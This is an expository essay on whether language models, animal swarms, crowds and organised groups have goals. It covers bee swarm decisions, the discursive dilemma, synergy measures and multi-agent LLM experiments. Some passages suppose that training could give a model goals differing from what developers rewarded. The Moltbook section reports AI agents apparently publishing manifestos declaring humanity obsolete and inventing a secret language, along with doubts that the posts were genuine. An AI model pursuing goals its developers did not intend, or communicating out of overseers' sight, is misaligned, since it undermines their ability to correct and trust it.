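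Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a desire, whether or not it has a mind. The quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real, lasting thing that shoppers can use even though many computers maintain it between them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account explains the machinery but neglects what the interaction is like. The machinery matters more for the question of goals, because if the owner of a desire lasts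 only as long as a conversation, a million conversations contain a million owners, whose desires may differ.

### Goals that come from training

A shopping list is about milk only because its writer meant it to be. Philosophers such as John Searle call this *derived* intentionality, and contrast it with the *original* intentionality of the shopper's own thoughts. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model's intentionality is derived from its training text, whose own intentionality is also derived. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because the model can't plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the designers' intentions can supply the meaning instead, but on either view any purpose the words serve comes from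 people.

Dennett replied with a story about a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The man has himself frozen inside a robot he designed to keep him safe for hundreds of years. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots in conditions he can't foresee, so it will form plans he never thought of. If the robot's goals are really the man's because he built it for his own purposes, then by the same reasoning human goals would really belong to our genes, because natural selection built human bodies in a way that preserves those genes.

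The parallel isn't exact, because the man had purposes to pass on and natural selection has none. A defender of original intentionality can say that this is why human goals are original. But then, oddly, if a designer built one robot and blind evolution produced another exactly like it, only the second would have goals of its own, and only because nobody had intended it to have them.

Evolution shows that what a process selects for can differ from what its products want. It favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception to avoid having children. If training gives a model goals, they might likewise differ from what developers rewarded.

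Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil might object that goals instilled by a developer are inauthentic, since authentic actions don't result from outside manipulation. Manipulation may affect whether the agent is free or deserves blame, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks the goal. Someone brainwashed by a cult into recruiting strangers still tries to recruit them, and her family can use that goal to predict what she will do.

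### Consciousness and moral status

On most of these accounts, having a goal doesn't require feeling anything. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires and doesn't require consciousness. Keeling and Street say the same of their characters. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan separately asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit something as unlike an animal as a chatbot.

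Many philosophers think that a being matters morally only if it can feel, so for them having a goal wouldn't by itself show that an AI system matters morally. Others give weight to agency. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and robust agency as two separate routes to moral significance that an AI system might take. They think AI companies have a responsibility to take this possibility seriously, though they don't claim that current systems matter morally.

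*AI Wellbeing* connects desires to welfare. Some theories hold that someone's life goes better when they get what they want. If such a theory is true and language agents have desires, frustrating those desires could make an agent worse off even if it felt nothing. Some readers will take this as a reason to care about language agents, and others as a reason to reject the theory.

A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, but we don't wrong it by opening a window and letting the room cool. Anyone who bases moral status on agency therefore has to say what moral status requires beyond having a goal in this sense. An AI agent could qualify if the requirement is planning, but not if it is keeping oneself alive.

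## Ant colonies, flocks, crowds and organised groups

People see purposes in flocks, ant colonies and crowds as readily as in chatbots. These groups make good test cases because their members are large enough to watch. An observer can work out what each bird or ant does, then check whether the purpose the group seems to have exists anywhere in it.

### Flocks

The computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock without drawing the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, remarks that the most puzzling thing about a real flock is its "strong impression of intentional, centralized control". His simulated birds, which he named boids, had no leader. Each followed three rules, listed here from the most urgent to the least:

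1. *Collision avoidance.* Steer away from nearby flockmates that are too close.
2. *Velocity matching.* Fly in the same direction and at the same speed as nearby flockmates.
3. *Flock centring.* Steer towards the average position of nearby flockmates.

The rules can conflict. When Reynolds averaged them, a boid heading for a wall might get one push to the left and another to the right, and fly straight on. The later version satisfies the most urgent rule first and gives the others whatever steering power is left.

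Boids looked like a flock only when each one responded mainly to its closest neighbours. In an earlier version of the simulation, each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and scattered boids all rushed to the same point at once.

In a simulated flock, each bird, or boid, responds to its neighbours, and no rule refers to the flock as a whole. When the flock meets a pillar, it splits, flows round both sides and often joins up again, as if it planned to stay together. Boids go left when their neighbours do, and those on the edge turn inwards because all their neighbours are on one side. A flock that aimed to stay together would search for its missing half, but Reynolds notes that two flocks far enough apart would ignore each other if perception were entirely local.

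Reynolds could also give a flock a destination by giving every boid the same target. Such a flock keeps heading for one place despite obstacles, but the animator chose that goal and each boid carries a copy of it. Even so, Reynolds had trouble getting flocks to go where he wanted.

A turn can spread through a flock of birds about three times as fast as it would if each bird waited to be startled by its neighbour. According to Reynolds, Wayne Potts proposed that the birds see the turn coming from some way off and time their own to match, like dancers in a chorus line. This is simpler than the ornithologist Edmund Selous's mistaken proposal in 1931 that thoughts pass directly between birds.

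### Ant trails

Many ants coordinate by changing their surroundings. An ant that has found food leaves a trail of pheromone, a scented chemical, as she walks home. Other ants tend to follow the trail, and they add pheromone to it if they find food. The pheromone evaporates, so the trail fades once the food runs out and ants stop adding to it. Biologists call this kind of coordination *stigmergy*, a word Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 for the way termites respond to their half-built nest.

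In 1989 Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues showed how an ant colony can find a short route through stigmergy. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to food with a bridge that had two branches, one much longer than the other. At first the ants chose at random. Those that happened to take the short branch reached the food and came back sooner, so that branch soon had more pheromone. More ants then chose it and added to the pheromone, until nearly all the traffic went that way, even though no ant had compared the two branches.

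The researchers also ran a version in which they added the short branch only after the ants had established a trail on the long one. Most of the ants kept using the long branch. The pheromone rule predicts the results of both experiments. The goal of finding the shortest route predicts only the first, because someone trying to save time would at least have tried the new branch.

The queen of an ant colony does not have a plan for it. Stanford Magazine's *life in the colonies* describes a harvester ant queen as an egg-layer whose chamber is "a delivery room rather than a command post". After she dies, her workers go on as usual for about a year, until they die too. Ants in a typical colony coordinate using only 10 to 20 kinds of signal, most of them chemical, according to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 7*.

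The trails still have a purpose in one sense that philosophers recognise, which ties purpose to natural selection. Colonies whose ants laid good trails collected more food and produced more new colonies, which is why ants lay trails today. In this sense, a trail is for feeding the colony, although no ant intends to feed it by the shortest route.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring, a crowded colony of honeybees divides. The queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they cluster on a branch while several hundred scouts look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. In a 2006 article in American Scientist, Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described how the scouts choose a site.

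A scout that finds a suitable hole returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its length gives the distance. She dances more of these circuits for a better site. Each time she revisits the site and comes back, she dances about 15 fewer circuits than before. A scout that starts with 90 circuits for an excellent site therefore performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one that starts with 30 for a mediocre site performs 30 + 15 = 45. The better site gets three times as many circuits at the start but seven times as many overall. Bees that follow a dance inspect the site themselves before they dance for it, so one scout's mistake doesn't spread far.

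The swarm can start preparing to leave before the dancers agree. Once about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, they start returning to the cluster and making a high-pitched "piping" signal, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. To test whether the number of scouts at a site was the trigger, Seeley and his colleagues put five identical nest boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Swarms then took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with only one box.

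Swarms also choose well. On an island with almost no trees, the researchers offered each swarm four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which gives a colony enough room. The scouts never found the large box first, but the swarm chose it in four out of five trials.

Scouts also sometimes butt a bee that is dancing for a different site and give a short buzz. Several of these *stop signals* make the dancer give up. Seeley and five colleagues (2011) set out two identical boxes and marked the scouts at one with pink paint and at the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

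Stop signals solve the problem of two equally good sites. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* sets out a model of the whole process. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and *u* the share committed to neither. Then

rate of change of *a* = γ*u* + ρ*ua* − α*a* − β*ab*.

The first term represents scouts that discover site A on their own, the second those recruited by dancers, the third those that lose interest, and the fourth those deterred by stop signals from B's supporters. The equation for *b* is the same with the letters swapped.

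Suppose site A has 60 scouts and site B has 40. Stop signals depend on meetings between the two sides, so both sides lose the same number, say five each, leaving 55 and 35. If dancers then recruit the ten free scouts in proportion to the size of each side, about six go to A and four to B, and A's lead grows from 20 to 22. Independent discoveries dilute the lead because they add equally to both sides. Seeley's team found that the swarm stays deadlocked with too few stop signals, while above a certain rate one side wins. If the sites are equal, the winner is a matter of chance, and if one is sufficiently better, the swarm should settle on it.

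Seeley's team point out that some models of decision-making in the brain work the same way. In those models, groups of neurons gather evidence for rival options and inhibit one another until one group's activity passes a threshold.

Saying that the swarm wants a good home is therefore much more useful than saying that a flock wants to stay together. It lets us predict that the swarm will pick the large box wherever the researchers put it, and that it will keep trying to reach a home after a setback. Sometimes a swarm takes off while scouts are still dancing for two sites. It can't fly in both directions, so it settles again and the scouts keep dancing until one site prevails.

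The swarm's preference for a roomy hole comes from individual scouts, each of which dances longer for a better site. But most bees never visit any site, and most scouts visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out. The swarm therefore compares sites even though hardly any of its bees do. Under accounts that define goals by behaviour alone, there is a good case that the swarm has a goal of its own.

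### Schelling's segregated city

The economist Thomas Schelling showed around 1970 that a group can produce a result that none of its members seeks. His model has two kinds of people scattered at random over a grid, with some squares left empty. Each person stays put if at least a certain share of their neighbours are of the same kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square.

Suppose people move only when fewer than 30% of their neighbours are like them, so everyone is happy to be in a clear minority. Ben has eight neighbours, and three of them (38%) are like him. If one of those three moves away, he has two out of seven, or 29%, so he moves too. His move may push someone else below 30%. He settles where more people are like him, which makes that area more attractive to his own group and less attractive to others. In a widely used computer version of the model, people start with about half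 of their neighbours like themselves and end up with about 70%. The map changes from a fine mixture of colours to large single-colour blocks.

Everyone in the model would have been content with a mixed neighbourhood, but someone who saw only the final map would probably conclude that these people disliked one another or that the city had planned the segregation. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend later found that segregation can develop even when everyone's favourite neighbourhood is exactly half and half.

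Segregation can arise without anyone intending it, as in the model, but in many American cities, governments and banks enforced it on purpose. A segregated map is consistent with either explanation, so finding out whether people intended the segregation requires other evidence, such as laws and lending records.

### Waves and crushes in crowds

People in a crowd have intentions, which makes crowds a useful contrast with ants. Every July more than 5,000 people pack into a square in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed them from the surrounding buildings in four different years for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025). As the square filled, people at first made only small, unconnected movements. When the density passed about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in circles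 that each took about 18 seconds.

Nothing outside the crowd set this rhythm, and 18 seconds is far longer than a step or a sway. The circles were as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise. When security staff divided the crowd in two after the opening, each half circled faster, because the period depends on the size of the space confining the crowd. Gu and colleagues explain the motion with a theory of friction and confinement that includes no assumptions about what anyone wants. A simulation in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) produced similar circles from a different mechanism, based on simple rules for how people's legs and bodies lose and regain balance.

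This kind of motion can kill people, as it did at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died and more than 500 were injured in July 2010. The only way in or out was through a tunnel and a ramp, where people going in opposite directions met. In *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, Helbing and Mukerji (2012) reconstructed the events from videos and found that people stumbled and fell on top of one another after crowd movements that nobody could control. They conclude that things can go terribly wrong with "no bad intentions from anyone", and reject the usual story of panic and ruthless pushing. People in a dense crowd can't see a few metres ahead, so someone near the back who takes half a step forward doesn't know that it adds to the pressure on a person at the front.

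Researchers have disagreed about how orderly these movements are. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen studied videos of a fatal crush during the 2006 pilgrimage to Mecca and saw smooth walking give way to stop-and-go waves and then to what they called turbulence. Gu and colleagues reanalysed videos from Duisburg and found the same regular circling as in Pamplona. If they are right, cameras could detect the rhythm early and warn organisers. They would also have shown that hundreds of people can move in step for many seconds without anyone, or the crowd itself, pursuing a goal.

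From a distance, a stadium wave looks much like a crowd crush, but nobody in the crush wanted it to happen, and the wave involves more intention. *Collective Rhythm as an Emergent Property During Human Social Coordination* describes the wave as the result of a simple rule: stand up when the person next to you does. No fan controls the wave once it is moving, but the fans who start one usually mean to, and most who join in know what they are taking part in. An observer could discover this difference only by asking the people involved.

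### Three judges and two questions

A court or a company, unlike a crowd, has procedures for forming a view and acting on it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some such groups are agents in their own right. Their argument begins with a puzzle about voting.

*Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* gives the standard version, in which three judges have to decide whether someone broke a contract. Suppose the defendant is a baker who supposedly promised not to open a second shop. By law, she is liable if the contract really did forbid it and she really did open one, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

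| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that followed the majority on every question would hold that the contract forbade the shop, that the baker opened it, and that she isn't liable. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*.

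The problem also arises when either of two conditions is enough. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit discusses a convicted man who should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence *or* if the police forced his confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet a majority favours a retrial.

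It might seem that a cleverer voting rule would help. Suppose the court wants a rule that counts every judge equally and treats every statement alike, so that whether it accepts a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Suppose also that the court has to take a view on every question. In the baker's case, there are two possibilities:

- *Two votes are enough.* The court accepts that the contract forbade the shop and that she opened it, so it has to find her liable. But two judges also accept the statement "she isn't liable", so the court must accept that as well, and it contradicts itself.
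- *Two votes are not enough.* The court then rejects both of the conditions for liability. It can't accept "she isn't liable" either, because that has only two votes. Since it has to take a view, it finds her liable for something that it believes she didn't do, under a contract that it believes didn't forbid it.

So no rule of this kind works. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the same is true for larger groups and for many other sets of connected questions.

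The group has to give something up. The court could drop the direct vote on the verdict and derive the verdict from the judges' votes on the two conditions. It would then find the baker liable, although two of its three judges think she isn't. Pettit argues that this view belongs to the court, since most of its members don't hold it.

Any group that makes plans faces the same pressure over time, even if it doesn't have to give reasons as courts do. Suppose a village committee must raise its fees or cut its newsletter to afford a gardener. Ana wants to keep the fees, hire the gardener and cut the newsletter. Ben wants to keep the fees and the newsletter and not hire a gardener. Carla wants the gardener and the newsletter, and would raise the fees. If they vote on one question each month, they will decide to keep the fees, hire a gardener and keep the newsletter, and then run out of money.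 To keep its promises, the committee has to let earlier decisions settle later ones, even when most members would then prefer otherwise.

### When a group is an agent

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set the same conditions for a group as for any other agent:

- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that specify how things should be.
- It can process both kinds of state so that it acts when the world doesn't match what it is after.

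They also require the group to do this reasonably consistently. A company qualifies if it keeps accounts, sets targets and changes its prices when it misses them. The crowd in Pamplona doesn't qualify, because nothing in it represents an outcome. A bee swarm might qualify in a rudimentary way, because the number of scouts at each site tracks how good the site is and determines where the swarm flies.

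Individualists reply that talk of group agents is only shorthand, because people do all the thinking and voting. Strategic voting gives their objection some force. Judge B, who believes that the baker never opened a second shop, can see that the court will find her liable under its procedure. To prevent this, he votes that the contract allowed a second shop, although he believes it forbade one. Judge C agrees with that vote, so the court rules that the contract allowed the shop and finds the baker not liable. An observer who treats the court as an agent will say that it believes the contract allowed the shop. But two of the judges, A and B, believe the contract forbade it, and nobody can understand the ruling without knowing why B voted as he did.

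List and Pettit argue that members' views don't determine the group's view, because the same three judges can reach opposite verdicts under different procedures without changing their opinions. They don't claim that anything happens in a group except through its members. An individualist can reply that a procedure is just something else that individuals follow. The two sides then agree on the facts, and disagree only about whether describing the group lets us predict anything that would be hard to predict from descriptions of its members.

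Whether it is useful to treat a group as an agent depends on the group. If one of three judges is voting strategically, it is better to think about the individual judges. But suppose a bank pursues a borrower for 25 years. The staff who approved the loan have all left, and those who now send the letters may not care whether the borrower pays. We can predict the letters, the phone calls and the court case by assuming that the bank wants its money back. A list of what each employee wants would be much longer and probably less accurate. Strategic voting is a good reason not to treat every committee as an agent, but it doesn't rule out group agents altogether.

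### Aunt Hillary

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a mind whose parts understand nothing, unlike a company, which contains people who understand its goals. *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), introduces an anteater who is friends with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. He converses with her by drawing lines in the damp ground with a stick and reading her answer in how the ants change their trails. When another character, Achilles, supposes that there must be some very clever ants in the colony, the anteater tells him that they are all "as dumb as can be". He also eats the ants, with Aunt Hillary's approval, because he is a friend of the colony and not of the ants.

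Later in the dialogue, the anteater explains that the same ants once made up a different colony with a different personality. After a flood scattered them, they regrouped in a new arrangement and became Aunt Hillary. So who she is depends on how the ants are arranged, not only on which ants they are.

Aunt Hillary is a fictional ant colony that converses with an anteater, and the story is an argument about what is possible. A tortoise in the dialogue compares the ants to neurons, which don't have to be intelligent for a person to hold an intelligent conversation. If mindless cells can make up a mind, then having mindless parts doesn't by itself prove that a system has no mind.

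In 1978 Ned Block asked readers to imagine the population of China connected by radio so that each person did the job of one neuron. He doubted that the nation would then feel anything. But if the connected nation controlled a robot that kept finding its way to a certain place, one could predict the robot's movements from that destination whether or not the nation felt anything.

### Is a language model like a swarm?

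People who compare a language model to an ant colony usually have its artificial neurons in mind. Like a boid, each neuron responds only to its own inputs and contains no plan for the sentence the model is writing. But the comparison is less informative for a network than for a flock. Finding that birds could flock without a leader was a discovery because a leader was a serious possibility, while nobody thought that a single artificial neuron had plans.

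The parts of a network also get their roles differently from the members of a flock. Every boid follows the same three rules, and the flock's shape comes from how the boids interact. Krakauer and colleagues stress that in systems that learn, each component undergoes its own adjustments. But training adjusts all the weights together to improve one score for the whole network, so its overall result shapes every part of it.

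Selection shaped the bee swarm, because colonies that chose bad homes were more likely to die out. No such process shaped the circling crowd in Pamplona or Schelling's city. When Seeley, Visscher and Passino varied the rules in a computer model of a swarm, they found that a quorum of 15 to 20 bees and dances that shortened by 15 to 20 circuits per visit each gave a good balance between speed and accuracy. Real bees behave in almost exactly this way. A trained network is also a product of selection, so it has more in common with a swarm than with a crowd. This doesn't show that the network has its training objective as a goal, since a selected system may pursue a different goal or none, but it makes comparisons with crowds a poor reason to dismiss the idea.

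Ants and bees also differ from artificial neurons in having interests of their own, which can conflict with the colony's. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs that would grow into their own sons, and other workers usually eat the eggs. Judges can have private motives too. An artificial neuron has nothing to gain or lose, so individualists can't argue, as they often do about groups, that the real agents are the members. If a language model contains an agent at all, it has to be the model, a large part of it, or a character that the model produces.

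The parts might instead be the millions of people who wrote the training text. They did have intentions, but a model's replies might combine their words into something none of them meant, as Schelling's residents produced segregated neighbourhoods that none of them wanted. For example, people may apologise for good reasons in customer service emails, on forums and in letters to friends, and a model trained on all of this may apologise far too much.

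However, the writers aren't parts of the model in the way that scouts are parts of a swarm. Losing half of its scouts may change a swarm's choice, but a finished model stays the same if half of the writers stop writing. The writers are closer to ants that have left a trail and moved on. The comparison is loose, because ants keep refreshing their trails, whereas a model's weights don't normally change while people are using it.

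The discursive dilemma suggests a test of whether a model does more than repeat the people who wrote its training text. Suppose that most people who write about a certain tax say that it reduces smoking, most say that anything that reduces smoking is worth doing, and most say that the tax isn't worth having. These majorities can conflict because, as with the judges, different people can make up each one. A model that gave the most popular answer to each question would give contradictory answers. If a model instead resolved the conflict the same way however a user approached the subject, its position would not simply be the majority's. This kind of consistency is one of the things that made the court look like more than three judges. However, the model might still have copied its position from one consistent author, and a consistent opinion is not in itself a goal.

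Crowds and segregated cities show that behaviour can look purposeful without anyone intending the result. This doesn't mean that collectives can't have goals, because swarms, banks and brains are collectives too. We have reason to say the swarm had a goal because it found the large box in different places and started again after a failed take-off. We could have said the same of the flock if it had gone back for its missing half. To apply this standard to a language model, researchers have to block its usual route to a result and see whether it finds another.

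## Groups of language-model agents

Developers increasingly run language-model agents in teams, and they often describe a successful team as more than the sum of its parts. This is usually only an impression. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose measuring emergence instead. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about some outcome that no part carries alone. They call this information *synergy*.

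### A light with two switches

One bit of information is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between two things, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the average number of bits that knowing *X* gives about *Y*. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts:

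*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*<sub>1</sub> + unique to *X*<sub>2</sub> + synergistic.

If two witnesses saw that a getaway car was red, their evidence about its colour is redundant, because either of them could have provided it alone. If only one of them saw the number plate, that information is unique to her.

A staircase light with a switch at each end is a pure case of synergy. The light is on if exactly one switch is up, a rule engineers call exclusive-or. Suppose each switch is up or down at random. Someone who sees only one switch has a 50% chance of guessing wrong about the light, while someone who sees both knows whether it is on. Each switch alone therefore gives zero bits of information about the light, and the two together give one bit, all of it synergy. The light has no goal, though, because the circuit has no mechanism for finding another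 way to light the stairs if the bulb fails.

Most devices are less clear-cut. Some factory presses run only while the operator holds down both of two buttons. If each button is down half the time at random, knowing the state of one gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the press is running, and knowing both gives 0.81. The amount of synergy can't be calculated from these figures alone, because they give three equations for four unknowns. One common definition sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, here 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition that counts only what a message could reveal about whether the press is running without revealing the state of either button. That definition gives 0.31 bits of synergy. Reports of synergy therefore need to state which definition they use.

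### Lamps and drones

For a group of agents, the target is usually what the group will do next. Riedl and Rosas describe three tests:

- *Emergence capacity.* For each pair of parts, calculate how much synergy their present states carry about their joint future, then take the median over all pairs.
- *Unique information.* Choose a summary of the whole group, and check whether it predicts the group's future in a way that the present states of the individual parts do not. This is the most rigorous test, but it requires full statistics on every part.
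- *The practical criterion.* Check whether the summary predicts its own future better than the parts do when one adds up their separate predictions.

The formula for the practical criterion is

Ψ = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+ℓ</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+ℓ</sub>),

where *V* is the summary, *X*<sub>k</sub> is the state of part *k*, and ℓ is the delay. A positive Ψ indicates synergy.

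Ten lamps each start on or off at random. Every second, a machine picks two of them and flips both. The number of lit lamps can change only by two or not at all, so whether it is even or odd, which we call *V*, never changes. The current value of *V* therefore gives one bit of information about its future value, while a single lamp gives none, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1.

In another example, ten identical drones fly side by side towards a beacon. *V* is the river bank the group is over, and the current bank determines which bank the group will be over a second later. *V* therefore again provides one bit of information about its own value a second later. But all the drones are over the same bank, so each one alone provides the same bit, and Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

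If someone flips a single lamp by hand, an even number of lit lamps becomes odd and stays odd. If the wind blows the drones off course, they turn back towards the beacon, and if someone moves the beacon, they follow it. The lamps have synergy but no goal. The drones have no synergy, but they do have a goal, at least on accounts that define goals by behaviour. A system's score on this test is therefore not evidence either way about whether it has a goal.

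Synergy, the information that members' states carry only in combination, might still help to settle whether a goal belongs to a group or to its members. Each drone has its own copy of the drones' goal, as each boid does when an animator gives them all a common target. A bee swarm, however, compares nest sites although hardly any of its bees do, so a description of one bee leaves out the comparison. If a group of AI agents pursued an outcome that no member was pursuing, we would expect the members' states to be informative mainly in combination.

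The measure's result can depend on what counts as a part, which outcome is predicted and how far ahead, and the theory doesn't determine these choices. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every part that has it. In the drone example, it subtracted ten bits when there was only one to subtract. The full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets. This can miss information that only larger groups carry. In the lamp example, even knowing nine of the ten lamps isn't enough to tell whether the total is even. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of information.

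The criterion also fits some standard examples of emergence badly. A magnetised bar, for instance, would score very low, because the direction of a single atom is enough to infer the bar's direction. Riedl and Rosas have precisely defined one of several meanings of "more than the sum of its parts".

### Synergy among attention heads

The parts can also be components of a single model. Riedl and Rosas summarise work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), who recorded how strongly each attention head in a language model responded to each token. They calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads. Redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. The middle layers contained a "synergistic core", in which pairs of heads jointly predicted what came next better than either head alone.

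The pattern appeared in several model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but not in networks with random weights, so training produces it. Switching off heads in the core reduced performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones. Targeting the core in further training brought larger gains with reinforcement learning, but not with training on worked examples. The human brain has a similar layout, with more redundancy in the areas for sensation and movement and more synergy in those for higher thought.

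A core like this might help a model combine different pieces of information. For example, some language models have wrongly answered the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance alone suggests walking. One has to consider the distance together with the purpose of the trip to notice this. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that models fail more often on tasks that depend heavily on this kind of combination.

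The core is a better candidate for emergent organisation than a jump in a test score. But the researchers measured the strength of each head's output, not its content, so we can't tell from the result what the heads were combining. A model would need to combine facts for both harmful and harmless tasks, such as planning a theft or solving a crossword.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the tests to groups of agents playing a guessing game that other researchers had devised for people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

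The game is hard for agents that all use the same strategy. Suppose the target is 123 and ten agents each halve the remaining range every time. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. Next they guess 12, for a total of 120, which is too low, and then 18, 15 and 13, which are all too high. They are stuck between 12 and 13, because ten equal guesses add up to a multiple of ten. To win, some agents have to guess differently from the rest, for example with three guessing 13 and seven guessing 12.

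Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got only the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might guess. One of these agents settled on a middle number and reasoned, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10".

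The practical criterion was above zero on average in all three conditions. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently than plain agents did, for instance by regularly guessing low, and agents that also thought about the others differed even more. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only in this third condition. Riedl takes this as a sign that these groups had settled into a stable pattern.

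Groups in the three conditions won about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This makes sense in a game where the agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses. Three of the four other models Riedl tried gave broadly similar results, though one of them, Qwen3, sometimes reasoned endlessly about what the other agents would do. The fourth, a small Llama model, mostly failed to stop oscillating.

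The evidence for synergy depends on pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on the practical criterion, less than the 5% expected by chance. The results also depend on the analysis. On the emergence-capacity test, the pass rate was 37% for plain groups, 44% for persona groups and 18% for groups whose agents thought about the others. But when Riedl sorted the guesses more finely and compared the groups with simulated agents that don't coordinate, only the groups whose agents thought about the others passed.

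The agents didn't develop a goal of their own, because every prompt gave them the goal of helping the group reach the hidden number. In the third condition, even the division of labour was partly Riedl's idea, since the prompt included the instruction to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Only the choice of which agents would guess high and which would guess low emerged without anyone deciding it. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into synergy, which also occurs in much simpler systems.

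Researchers could test whether such a group pursues the total collectively by secretly replacing one agent with a program that always guesses 50. If the other nine lowered their guesses and still hit the target, the group would show some of the bee swarm's persistence.

### Conventions that nobody chose

A group of agents can also settle on a convention without being prompted to. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. Agents met in pairs, and each chose a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and had no view of the whole population, but the population came to agree on a single name.

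Agents can settle on a shared name without a leader or a vote. An agent that has just matched its partner using a name is likely to use it again, so a name that gets slightly ahead produces more matches and spreads further, much as ants reinforce a busy trail. Each agent aims to match its partner, without aiming for everyone to use that particular name.

The researchers also found that a population could strongly favour one name even though agents without any history showed no preference. Suppose new agents choose A and B equally often, but give up B more readily than A after a failed match. Testing new agents one at a time would reveal no bias, yet a large population would nearly always end up with A. Developers who test a model only on its own could miss such an effect. In other experiments, a small group of agents that stuck to a different name imposed it on the rest of the population.

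In the minority experiments, the agents kept trying to match their partners, and that was enough to change the name. This also suggests that the population was not attached to its convention, because we would expect attached agents to protect the old name, for example by refusing to copy the newcomers.

### The religion on Moltbook

Unlike the naming game, which was a controlled experiment, Moltbook was open to the internet. This discussion site, modelled on Reddit, launched in late January 2026 for AI agents only, though people could watch. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered. They appeared to debate whether they were conscious, start a crustacean-based religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and invent a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

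People soon raised doubts, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects several of them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that some of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts from accounts that people used for marketing, or posts that did not exist. Some people also stood to gain from the excitement, since one related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

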